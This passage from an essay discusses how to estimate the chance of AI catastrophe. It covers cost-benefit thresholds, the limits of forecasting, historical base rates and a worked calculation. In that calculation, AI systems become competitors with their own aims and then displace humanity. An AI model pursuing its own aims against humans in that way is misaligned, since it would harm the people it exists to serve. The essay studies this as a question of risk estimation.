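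The best reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The rule is worth its price if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody writes down a number. Another commenter argued that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay claims. Policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

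This reply seems right that an estimate is needed, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. In the example, a government only needs to know whether the chance is above 0.1%. The power-law table has results both above and below that threshold, so the government would have to decide without knowing which applies.

Smaller harms that people can observe would give some evidence about larger ones. If AI caused ten times as many serious accidents next year, it would be sensible to raise estimates of larger accidents, even without a precise formula. Harford sees the value of such evidence but doubts that a good forecast is enough. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully predicted world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machines would provide it. The growth went to laptops and game consoles. An accurate forecast of the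 number of AI accidents could be similarly useless to a government that had prepared for the wrong kind. Harford also suspects that people exchange probabilities of doom to avoid discussing regulation, jobs and misinformation.

### Two rival starting points

People who want a starting estimate despite these objections usually base it on one of two facts about history. No technology has ever ended humanity, and more capable groups and species have often displaced less capable ones.

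The history of technology supports a low estimate, though less strongly than it seems. Any surviving civilisation will find that no technology has wiped it out, however high the risk was. The absence of smaller catastrophes is better evidence, because people would have survived to record them. Steinhardt found no technological accident that killed even 1% of humanity, although technology made the deadliest wars deadlier.

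Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated what this kind of reasoning implies by collecting other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons. The estimates ran from zero to 0.056%, with a weighted average of 0.005%. Another class in the same work, based on the extinction of intelligent species, gave estimates from less than one in a billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 6%, while the weighted geometric mean, which gives much less influence to the highest estimates, was about 400 times lower, at 0.014%.

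Displacement has clear precedents, but people tend to remember the cases where it happened. Most new predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey adapts or the predators starve once prey becomes scarce. Humans were an exception because they ate many things and could live almost anywhere. When Europeans colonised the Americas, disease killed more people than war, so the Europeans' greater capability was only part of the cause of displacement there.

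The history of displacement is relevant only if AI systems become competitors with aims of their own, and the record of technology only if they remain tools. A forecaster can use both by estimating how likely each case is. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that AI systems become competitors this century, and a 30% chance that they would then displace humanity. Multiplying these gives 1.5%, and the risk from AI as a tool, at around 0.005%, adds almost nothing. If she raises the 5% to 50%, the total rises to 15%. History is of some help in estimating the 30%, but not in estimating whether AI systems will become competitors.
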